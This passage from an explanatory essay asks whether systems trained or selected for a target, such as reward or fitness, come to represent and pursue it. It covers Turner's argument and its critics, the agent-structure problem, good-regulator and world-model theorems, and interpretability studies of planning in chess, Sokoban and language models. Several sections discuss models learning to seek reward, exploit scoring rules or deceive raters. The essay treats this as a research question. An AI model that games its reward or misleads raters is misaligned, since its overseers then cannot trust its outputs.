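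Tooby and Cosmides attribute most or all of that growth to better food production and medicine, which could hide many other mechanisms that no longer work well. They also mention the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose families averaged more than ten children. Hardly any outsiders have tried to copy them. Prosperous people in industrial countries have far fewer children than they could support, which is hard to explain if they are trying to maximise their fitness.

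They go further and argue that no device could maximise fitness in all circumstances. The fitness effects of an action come long after it, so an organism has to rely on cues it can observe at the time. Their example is a mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their early childhood together. For most of human history those people were usually siblings, and the mechanism prevented inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, even though they were suitable partners. The mechanism would also fail to deter siblings who grew up apart. Any cue can become unreliable if the environment changes enough, and a device that used no cues could only act at random.

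This shows that nothing can succeed at maximising fitness everywhere, but it leaves open whether anything could try. A chess program can have winning as its goal even though it cannot observe the win when it makes its opening move and relies on cues such as how many pieces each side has. A person who has read some biology could decide to have as many descendants as possible and pursue that intelligently, with some mistakes. Tooby and Cosmides seem to go too far in thinking that goals of this sort are probably impossible to build into any computational system, but they do establish that selection for fitness produced people who mostly aim at other things.

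Another reason not to expect to find fitness inside an organism is that nothing in nature calculates it. Suppose that birds eat more green beetles than brown ones, and that beetles inherit their colour. The next generation will contain more brown beetles. This describes selection completely without the word "fitness", which is needed only to say *how strongly* the brown beetles are favoured. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without it. Saying that fitness decides which variants persist is therefore convenient shorthand.

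Reinforcement learning differs here because software actually calculates the reward and uses it to change the network, so one might expect the trained system to contain the reward.

### A policy made of one number

Take a slot machine with two arms, which researchers call a two-armed bandit. The left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. The policy consists of a single number, θ, and a formula that turns it into a probability:

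P(left) = 1/(1 + e^−θ)

When θ is 0, the policy chooses left half the time. Larger values favour left and negative values favour right.

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, changes θ after each choice:

θ ← θ + α × R × (slope of log P(choice) with respect to θ)

R is the reward, and α is the step size, here 1. The slope gives the direction to move θ to make the choice just made more likely. For this policy, the slope is 1 − P(left) after a left choice and −P(left) after a right choice. A reward of 1 therefore makes the choice more likely next time, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

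The logarithm is there because of what the algorithm cannot observe. The quantity to increase is the average reward:

J = P(left) × R(left) + P(right) × R(right)

Increasing J requires moving θ in the direction in which J rises, but the algorithm receives only the chosen arm's reward, so it has to estimate that direction from single choices. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so a rare choice gets a proportionately larger update when it occurs. The larger update exactly offsets the choice's rarity, and the average update equals the slope of J. At θ = 0, for example, the slope of J is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The update is 0.5 after a left choice and 0 after a right choice, and each happens half the time, so the average update is also 0.25.

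A short run of training might go like this:

| Choice | Reward | Change in θ | New θ | New P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left | 1 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Left | 1 | +0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

If we now stop training and swap the rewards, so that right earns 1 and left earns 0, the policy still chooses left 71% of the time. Its average reward drops from 0.71 to 0.29 and stays there however long it plays. If training continues instead, the first rewarded right choice lowers P(left) to 0.54 and the second lowers it to 0.41. The policy adapts to the new rewards only when the learning algorithm updates it. Drexler's 2019 chapter on reward, covered in "Optimised wholes and the goals of their parts", also relies on this distinction between the learning algorithm and the policy.

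The policy consists of the formula for P(left) and the number 0.88, neither of which refers to reward. R appears only in the update rule, and deleting that rule after training would not change any choice. The number also does not record why left was rewarded. It could be 0.88 because the developer wanted left choices for their own sake, because the developer wanted red and the left arm was red, or because somebody typed it in by hand.

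A policy with one number is too small to have much of a goal. A large network is large enough to represent reward, and nothing in the REINFORCE formula prevents such a representation from forming. The example shows only that an algorithm can steadily increase average reward while the policy it is shaping contains no information about reward.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) makes a similar argument about much larger networks in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He imagines an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it each time it succeeds. A reward optimiser would leave the rubbish and try to press the button.

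Turner thinks we shouldn't expect this by default. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and while the AI is learning, those are presumably about rubbish, bins and how to pick things up. The button presses therefore build a system that recognises rubbish and moves it. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less tempting. If the AI later works out that pressing the button would change it so that it presses the button more often, it has no obvious reason to press it, since nothing in its training strengthened a tendency to seek updates.

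Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not show that the agents optimise reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimise it, so he concludes that being selected for X does not always mean optimising X. He adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for whatever goes with reward in training. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

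Another objection is mathematical. In the example of the key and the door, the value of opening the door spread back to picking up the key. Theorems about some learning methods guarantee that, under the right conditions, value will spread through every situation in this way until the agent collects as much reward as possible. Turner points out that if this happened in people, the value of a rewarding enough drug on the other side of the world would spread back until we all set off to get it. The theorems do not apply to us because we do not try everything, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

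He also argues that reward does not express how good an outcome is. A comment in the discussion *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* illustrates this with a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards it for lifting its front paws slightly because this helps teach it to stand, even though nobody cares about slightly raised paws themselves.

Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. He thinks some people care about it for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to develop a secondary, relatively weak interest in it. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

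### What the model receives

Sam Ringer's essay *Models don't get reward*, from the same year, covers much of the same ground but focuses more on where the reward goes. Ringer asks the reader to pretend that the model is conscious and imagine training from its side. It wakes up with no memories, does various things and suddenly loses consciousness. Then it wakes up, again with no memories, and is slightly more inclined to do some things than before, although it never received anything like a reward.

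*Models don't get reward* describes two ways that training could lead a model to mislead people, in place of the common story that models want reward and discover they can get more of it by fooling people. In the first, human raters approve some misleading answers without realising they are misleading, and training makes such answers more likely, whether or not the model is trying to mislead anybody. In the second, training produces a model with an internal goal that usually coincides with the raters' approval, and the model deceives people because that serves its goal. The remedies may differ, since better raters would help with the first problem but might not remove a goal that the model already has.

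Ringer goes too far, however, in treating it as obvious that a model that never sees its reward will not learn the goal "get more reward". People can want things they will never see. Many hope to be admired by posterity, and a student could work hard for a good mark in an exam even if the results would come out only after her death. If a model can form an idea of how its work will be scored, it can aim for a high score without ever receiving one. Since the model doesn't receive the reward, comparing it to a dog trained with biscuits gives no reason to expect it to want reward, but it still could.

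Some systems are also given the selection criterion. One commenter on the essay notes that a developer can give a model its reward as an input, though common methods do not.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, questioned whether any of this was new. In the discussion under Turner's essay, he said that the paper already contained the basic point and that its account of deception would make no sense otherwise. Turner replied that the paper still calls reward an "objective", while he would not. Van Merwijk thought this was a difference in terminology, and he seems to be largely right. But Turner's own experience suggests that the terminology does mislead people, since he completed a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning while still believing that agents try to maximise reward.

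### Systems that plan for reward

The bandit policy could not respond when the rewards changed. Suppose we replace it with a program that stores a predicted reward for each arm and always chooses the arm with the higher prediction. If someone changes the stored predictions from "left 1, right 0" to "left 0, right 1", the program switches arms immediately, even though it has never been rewarded for choosing the right-hand arm. Its choices depend on predicted reward, so it clearly aims at predicted reward.

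More capable systems work on this principle. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those it predicts will lead to a win, which is also what its training rewards. Developers sometimes generate several answers with a language model, score each with a *reward model* (a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer) and show the user only the highest-scoring one. The combined system selects answers for predicted reward, even if the language model that wrote them does not.

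Turner accepts that the learning method may matter. In a note he added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2023, he wrote that the essay concerns "model-free" policy gradient methods. These methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, adjust a policy directly without building a separate model of the world for it to plan with.

But a model-free method can also produce a policy that responds to reward. Suppose the bandit's payoffs swap occasionally during training, and the policy receives its last choice and the resulting reward as input. A good rule is then to repeat the last choice if it was rewarded and switch if it was not. REINFORCE can teach a suitable network this rule. If we then freeze the network and swap the payoffs, it will go unrewarded once and then switch arms. The same learning algorithm produced θ = 0.88, but this policy's choices depend on reward, because that was the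 way to score well in its training environment.

A system with a planner could still learn different predictions about which plans are good. The AI with the rubbish could predict that plans ending with rubbish in the bin are good, or that plans ending with a pressed button are good, because both predictions fit everything that has happened so far. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on model-based learning and the brain, commented on Turner's essay that after a few early successes an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both. Instead of Turner's claim, he would have made the weaker one that such an agent may or may not end up pursuing reward.

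Turner replied to one critic by describing an agent that foresees how a reward would change it and avoids that reward, as someone might avoid an addictive drug. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that could predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and would pursue it unless something else mattered more. Turner answered that people noticed that vices are habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain. That is a fair answer about people, but an AI that has read about its own training would already know about its reward mechanism.

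### When thoughts about reward pay off

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more general difficulty in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. A system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time.

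The bandit formula helps to show when this would happen. Suppose that a network approaches each task in one of two ways. With probability p it works out what the scoring rule will reward, and otherwise it simply tries to do the task. The first approach earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and the second in 80%, because the scoring rule occasionally accepts bad work. If θ sets p just as it set P(left), then with a step size of 1 the average REINFORCE update is:

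0.9 × p(1 − p) − 0.8 × p(1 − p) = 0.1 × p(1 − p)

This is positive, so on average training makes the network think about scoring more often. Real networks do not divide their reasoning so neatly, but the disagreement depends on two quantities in the formula, the difference in success rates and how often the network thinks about scoring to begin with.

If the two approaches succeed equally often, the average update is zero. Christiano thinks this would require the reward to match the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that when people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by reasoning about what the raters will like. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a penalty on certain kinds of network, may still favour the approach that scores slightly lower. An agent that already cares about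 the task might also avoid situations in which it would learn to prefer reward.

If p is close to zero, so is the update, because training cannot strengthen a thought that never occurs. Turner relied on this in 2022 when he asked why an AI that puts rubbish away in a blue room should start out thinking about reward any more than about keeping the walls blue.

Pre-training gives a language model the concepts of reward, examiners and marking schemes, and exposes it to many descriptions of people who work to the test. Thoughts about scoring may therefore occur fairly often from the start of reinforcement learning, which makes a large difference to the speed of the process. In the example above, if the steps are small, p takes about nine thousand times as long to reach one half from one in a million as from one in a hundred. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect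 of pre-training. In 2025 he added that he had failed to see that it would make such thoughts available early, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

This seems to be the most serious reply, since it applies to the systems people use and does not depend on anyone building a planner. But it does not show that reward-seeking will prevail, because thoughts about doing the task well are also available from the start, and training strengthens them too whenever they lead to reward.

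Developers also select among training methods and finished models, keeping those that score well across many tasks and building the next generation on them. If systems that plan for predicted reward score higher, developers will tend to end up with such systems, even if REINFORCE alone would rarely have produced one. But developers also reject models that they catch exploiting the scoring rule. This works against obvious reward-seeking, but does little about a model that seeks reward by doing what its developers can see and approve of.

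### Where the inference fails

The first step in the inference from "optimised for X" to "wants X" is that a system selected for X reliably produces X. This step fails outside the conditions in which selection took place. Selection shaped both the Efe smokers and the frozen bandit policy, but their behaviour in new conditions served the selection criterion badly.

The next inference, from reliably producing X to representing and pursuing it, fails even when conditions stay the same. While choosing left is rewarded, the bandit policy gets more and more reward as training continues, but it never contains a representation of reward. This one case shows that the inference is logically invalid, no matter how many other systems turn out to pursue reward.

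Selection can shape a system without giving it the selection criterion, but that doesn't show that selected systems rarely pursue the criterion. Evolution, often cited as evidence on this point, is a doubtful guide. Christiano considers the human case fairly weak evidence about trained AI, because so much besides the search for high reward shapes what people want. Also, no early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who pursued it, whereas a language model has the concept of reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Whether training then turns that concept into a goal depends on the model, the tasks and the scoring rule, and researchers have to find out by experiment. "What reward-trained models turn out to pursue" covers those experiments, along with Turner's later predictions.

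## Whether goal-directed behaviour needs goal-directed machinery

Four robots could each clean the same small office and return to a charging dock when their batteries run low. The first contains a table that lists a motor command for every possible sequence of sensor readings. The second keeps a wall on its left until it bumps into the dock. The third drives towards a radio signal from the dock and corrects its course whenever the signal weakens. The fourth has a map, works out where different routes would take it, and picks the shortest one to the dock. If the office is simple enough, all four get back every evening, and you could not tell them apart from a log of their arrivals.

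Only the fourth robot searches among options for one that scores well, as Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. To infer that a system represents and pursues X from the fact that it reliably produces X, we therefore need some reason to think it is more like the fourth robot than the other three. The robots behave differently when the office changes. If someone moves the dock to a pillar in the middle of the room, the wall-follower will circle the room until its battery dies. A glass partition may trap the robot that follows the signal, and the table still holds commands for the old layout. The planner can reach the dock once it has a new map.

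### Steering without searching

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a satellite does not, because a knock puts it into a new orbit and it does not return. A tree also qualifies, since the definition does not require motivation.

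Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees. Flint adds a robot to the valley to get the ball to the bottom. The ball alone recovers from a push, but with the robot's help it also gets past a barrier. But the robot makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a few bits in its memory might break it or make it push the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this second possibility *retargetability*, meaning that a tiny change gives the system a different target and leaves it just as good at reaching targets. The ball and valley alone can't be retargeted this way. A tree is somewhere in between, since growing leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

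Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition of an optimiser, which he thought covered only half of what people mean by the word. In *selection*, a process can try many options, learn how good each one is, and output only the best. For example, an algorithm might test different settings for a neural network. In *control*, the system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot go back to try another path, and every adjustment it makes affects what it can do next.

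Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition counts a system as having a goal only if it compares alternatives internally and selects among them. Demski was not convinced by this restriction, because it leaves out some powerful controllers. A plant contains no obvious representation of a target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. It would be reasoning about how to reach its target but would still have no goal under the 2019 definition.

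A chess program has to play one actual game in which every move matters, and it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski describes putting a search inside a controller like this as the best way known to build a very powerful controller, but he suspects that systems start to look like agents before that stage.

An internal search does not guarantee that a system can steer its surroundings, either, because the search depends on the accuracy of the system's model. One commenter on Demski's essay points out that a system with a badly wrong model may look for excellent plans and achieve nothing. The fourth robot would be in this position if it had a map of the wrong office.

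### The agent-structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisation, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. The question is now called the agent-structure problem, and a topic page of that name on the online forum LessWrong says that the internal structure usually includes some kind of search.

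A large enough table could reproduce the behaviour of any agent, but Garrabrant did not accept the first robot as a counterexample, because something must have filled in its table. Perhaps the only way to get so many good commands into the right rows is to run an agent and record what it does. His conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, good and bad, because picking out a good one would again take an agent.

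This reply may save the conjecture, but it does not help show that the system in front of us has a goal. If engineers filled in the table by recording the fourth robot, the search took place in that robot. The discussion under Garrabrant's question considered a similar case, the *Sphex* wasp, which does the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. One commenter wondered whether the wasp was part of a larger agent that includes its ancestors, with evolution supplying the search. Garrabrant wanted his notion of architecture to be broad enough to include evolution. But then the agent-like architecture behind a system's behaviour may belong to the optimisation pressure that shaped it, while the system only carries out the results.

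Garrabrant also thought that evolution might not get much beyond *Sphex*-like behaviour without producing creatures that do their own searching, which would make the conjecture more relevant to capable systems. But he mostly expected that nobody would find definitions that made the conjecture both true and useful.

A more practical problem with lookup tables is their size. Suppose a robot receives ten yes-or-no readings at every step. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of readings after one step and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible histories after five. If each row stores a single bit, for left or right, a table covering five steps takes up about 140 terabytes. A sixth step makes it about a thousand times larger. A route-finding program, by contrast, fits on a page. Any limit on memory therefore favours compact procedures that work in many situations over lists of answers. It does not favour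 planning in particular, since "keep the wall on your left" is shorter than any route-finding program.

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, that tried to turn Garrabrant's question into mathematics. Their proposal starts with all policies up to a certain length, which excludes the giant tables. It then runs each policy in a wide range of environments and discards those that perform badly. The team hoped for a theorem about the survivors. If struct(π) measures how agent-like the inside of a policy π is, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent, the theorem would state that

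struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε

for every surviving policy, and that ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the required performance gets closer to the best possible.

The answer depends heavily on details such as the length limit and the choice of environments. If the length limit is too strict, no policy performs well enough to survive. If the environments are all mazes without loops, the rule of following the left wall solves every one and survives without any agent structure. The team did not settle on a definition of struct, so they had neither a precise conjecture nor a proof. Altair said he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

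### Good regulators and their models

Other researchers have proved theorems about one part of the architecture, the model of the world. The oldest is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, by the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby (1970). They consider a regulator whose action R combines with the state S of some system to produce an outcome Z, as when a hunter adjusts to the flight of a pheasant. They count regulation as successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the entropy of Z.

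The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore needs only one response to each state. Its action is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They concluded that a brain, if it is an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by building models of its environment.

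The proof is far too weak to support the conclusion. A function can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens could qualify as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state of the system, so it has nothing to infer. The criterion of success is odd too, because a heating system that keeps a room at exactly 50 degrees would meet it by making outcomes perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby themselves note that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex. Thobani objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that such a definition applies even to systems that do not use a model. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that an agent can use.

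John Wentworth suggests that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title of any mathematics paper he has seen. He offered a repair to its theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He imagines a regulator that receives information in two rounds. After the first round it must choose what to store, and in the second it learns, among other things, which of many possible games it will play. It is like a student who may bring one small card of notes to an exam but doesn't know the questions. Wentworth proves that if the regulator must play every game optimally while storing as little as possible, its memory must amount to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. This holds only if the range of games is rich enough that any two different sets of probabilities would call for different play in at least one game.

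This is a much better reason to expect a real model, because the regulator has to keep any information that might turn out to matter. But the student's card of notes doesn't specify which question to answer, and in Wentworth's set-up the game likewise comes from outside the regulator.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach, close to Dennett's intentional stance. They begin with a set of acceptable states, such as a room being between 19 and 25 degrees. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps the state within that set indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to what it senses.

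The theorem covers systems that seem to manage without any model, but only because the beliefs it attributes to them can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues also say that the observer chooses the set of acceptable states, perhaps because the observer designed the machine or has a theory about how the organism evolved. The set is not a physical property of the system. The theorem therefore shows how to attribute beliefs to a system once someone has decided what its goal is.

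### General agents and world models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), from Google DeepMind, proves a stronger result. An agent that keeps performing well when its surroundings change in a wide variety of ways must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise, and the model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. For example, a forecaster can do well by knowing that a falling barometer goes with rain. To keep predicting well when somebody tampers with the barometer, the forecaster also needs to know that the barometer does not cause the rain.

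The second result concerns new tasks in the same surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what can be recovered from an agent that carries out a wide range of instructions. One of their examples is a maintenance robot told to repair a machine *or* fetch an engineer. A competent robot will attempt whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence of the odds.

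A simple case shows how an experimenter can derive a model from an agent's choices. A lever opens a hatch 70% of the time, and an optimal agent is told either to press a red button and then open the hatch at most k times in ten pulls, or to press a blue button and then open it more than k times. When k is 6, the agent presses blue, because that option has a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, it presses red, which has a 62% chance. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the lever works between 65% and 74% of the time without ever seeing it move. Longer sequences of pulls narrow the range.

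Richens and colleagues prove that this works for every transition in the environment. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a goal the agent can handle. The failure rate δ means that the agent always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Raising δ to 0.9 raises the bound to about 0.2, but the bound falls to 0.02 if n is also raised to 10,001. Even an unreliable agent must encode a good deal of information about the world if it can sometimes complete very long tasks.

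By contrast, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that cares only about the next step and acts optimally on all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

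The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Acting at random does not hide what an agent knows. For example, if one option has a 90% chance of success and the other has 10%, an agent that achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate must choose the better option at least 77.5% of the time. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be quite so general, because goals that offer a choice between just two sequences are enough.

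These results constrain what a capable agent can fail to represent, but they aren't results about goals, because the goal is an input in all of them. The experimenter writes an instruction, and the policy receives it along with a history and returns an action. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method recovers a world model from a policy and a goal. Because their method needs the goal at the start, it can't discover a goal of the agent's own.

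The theorem does not show that the agent plans, either. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it. They assume nothing about architecture, so the theorem also applies to lookup tables. A table with a good command for every history and every instruction would contain a world model in their sense, because an experimenter could recover the probabilities by looking up the right rows. The theorem therefore constrains what a general agent must know but leaves Garrabrant's question open.

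### When training should favour search

Even if general competence does not logically require a search, training might still tend to produce one. Hubinger and colleagues list conditions they expected to make this more or less likely. In some tasks, a search would not improve performance, so training would not favour one. Noughts and crosses, for example, has simple rules for perfect play, and a network that has learned them would play no better by looking ahead.

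Variety should have the opposite effect. Rules of thumb have to work in every situation the system might meet, whereas a search can work out what to do in the situation it is actually in. Hubinger and colleagues express this with a toy model. Suppose that training has a total budget P of optimisation to spend, and that the environment contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do an amount x of its own searching costs f(x). Training spreads whatever is left over the N situations, but the network can apply all of its searching to each one. The best choice of x is the one that maximises

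(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for example, that P is 100 and f(x) = x². With a single situation, the best x is 0.5, so nearly the whole budget goes into ready-made rules. With ten situations it is 5, and a quarter of the budget goes into search. With twenty it is 10, which uses up the whole budget. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their assumptions are questionable, and real situations usually have something in common, so that one rule covers many of them. But the model does capture why plants can rely on fixed responses only if those responses are simple, whereas an animal that can think can handle situations its ancestors never met.

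Pressure towards short descriptions should also favour search. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes. If training favours simple networks strongly enough, it could produce a network that solves all mazes even though it has seen only one. Hubinger and colleagues thought that larger networks and networks with memory would be more likely to search, because they have more room for the computation. They also suggested that a system that has to predict people, who often plan, might learn to reason about planning and then use the same machinery to make its own plans.

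Other conditions make search less likely. A penalty on the time a network takes to answer favours rules prepared in advance. Search may also be hard for gradient descent to find, because it improves a network in small steps and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Developers in 2019 also used far more computation to train a network than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this favoured networks of highly tuned rules of thumb.

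Several of these conditions now favour search more than they did in 2019. Language models handle a very wide range of tasks and learn from text written by people, and many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them memory and time. However, the 2019 paper only predicts where search is likely to appear. Its most specific case is chess, where existing programs used a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues thought an ordinary network that learned to play well without one would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own.

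### What researchers have found inside networks

Later evidence from chess networks is mixed. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a large network to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program, would evaluate moves. The network then played very strong blitz chess against people by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation, without any program exploring the moves that might follow. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish searched to produce all the evaluations the network learned from. This is a good example of Garrabrant's point about causal history. The network's play also does not show whether something like a search takes place between its layers.

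To find that out, researchers have to examine a system's internal workings. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the hand-written search that normally accompanies it. In positions with a forced sequence of good moves, the researchers replaced the network's internal activity for one square of the board with its activity from a slightly different position. Doing this to the square where a *later* move in the sequence would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. A simple classifier could also often predict, from the network's internal activity, the move it would choose on its next turn.

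This is evidence that the network takes some of its own future moves into account, as Hubinger and colleagues had expected. It does not show a general search through many alternatives, and looking ahead was especially useful in these positions. A network could look ahead in sharp positions and rely on pattern recognition in quiet ones, as human players do.

The evidence from Sokoban is in some ways better. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Richens and colleagues mention work on Sokoban agents as a sign that planning can emerge in systems trained without an explicit world model. In that work, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from an agent's internal activity which way it would later push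 a box across each square. The predicted pushes formed whole routes, which the agent extended and corrected before it moved. When the researchers changed the internal activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow that one.

The last step matters because a classifier can mislead. As Richens and colleagues point out, it may be unclear whether the network already contained the information or the classifier computed some of it. If changing the activity produces the matching change in behaviour, that is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the route to decide what to do.

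Language models also plan ahead, at least sometimes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". A model that chose each word only by looking back at the earlier ones would not behave like this.

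### Many shallow circuits

Language models could plan in a few cases but generally work in a very different way. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 LessWrong essay, starts with a prediction its author would have made in 2019: that systems as capable as the language models of 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control. The author now thinks that prediction would have been wrong, because the models are capable without any apparent agent structure.

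The proposed explanation is that a language model stores a huge number of small computations, or circuits, on top of one another in the same weights. Each circuit is shallow, meaning it takes few steps in sequence, because the network has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each word. The model selects circuits that suit the situation and combines them. This would be a table whose rows contain short programs instead of finished answers, so it could be vastly smaller than the first robot's table. The author sees some support for this in how models tackle hard problems. They often try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to design a better strategy.

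The essay treats the single word that a model outputs at each step as a bottleneck that makes serious planning difficult. Commenters raised several good objections. One was that a model can also use its internal activity from earlier words, which holds far more information. Another was that human thoughts may well come from equally crude mechanisms and still add up to something impressive. The author accepts that written-out reasoning complicates the argument, because it lets a model take many more steps in sequence, and puts the balance at roughly 55% "agents" and 45% "stochastic parrots".

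An earlier essay, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, makes the disagreement look smaller. It suggests that networks may well search or plan, but that they do so by combining rules of thumb. A chess network could have one rule that proposes a promising move, another that identifies the likely reply and a third that detects a lost queen, and together these would amount to looking ahead. If so, finding shallow circuits in a network does not show that it cannot plan, just as finding neurons in a person's brain does not show that the person cannot plan.

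### A plan and a standing goal

Clear evidence that a system plans does not show that it has a *standing goal*, an outcome it keeps pursuing from one task to the next, even when nobody has asked for it. A route planner, for example, searches through thousands of routes but has no standing goal of getting anyone to their destination. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasted for one line of verse, and the model switched to another rhyme when the researchers removed the first. If it had a goal in writing the couplet, it was presumably to produce a line that rhymed and made sense, which is what the prompt called for.

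The game-playing networks are harder to classify because they do the same task every time. The Sokoban agent represents routes that take its boxes to the marked squares. Experiments that changed these routes show that the agent uses a plan, but they didn't identify anything inside it that represents "boxes on marked squares" and makes it prefer one plan to another. The preference could be spread through all the circuits that build the plans, as the target of a tree's growth is spread through its cells.

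The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations shows that a system can play strongly without consistently pursuing a win. Ruoss and colleagues found that when the network was far ahead, many moves had almost the same predicted chance of winning, and it could switch between them without finishing the game. A player who wanted to win would pick one winning plan and stick to it. The network had learned to judge individual moves extremely well, and for most of a game this looked the same as trying to win.

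Flint's idea of retargetability suggests a better test for a stored goal. Researchers would need to find something inside a network that stays the same while its plans change, and then alter it. If the system still planned just as well but towards a different outcome, this would be good evidence that they had found its goal. If it merely started to play badly, they could not tell what they had broken. A route planner passes the same test whenever someone types in a new address, so a positive result would not show that the system had a standing goal. For that, the goal would also have to stay in place when the instructions changed.

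## Measuring goals from behaviour

Researchers can find and alter a goal stored inside a network only if they have access to the network and some idea of where to look. Often they have only a record of what a system did, such as which way a mouse turned in a maze. Several groups have tried to measure how far a system acts as if it had a goal, such as getting cheese. Most start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if assuming so helps to predict its behaviour.

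### Agents, devices and changed effects

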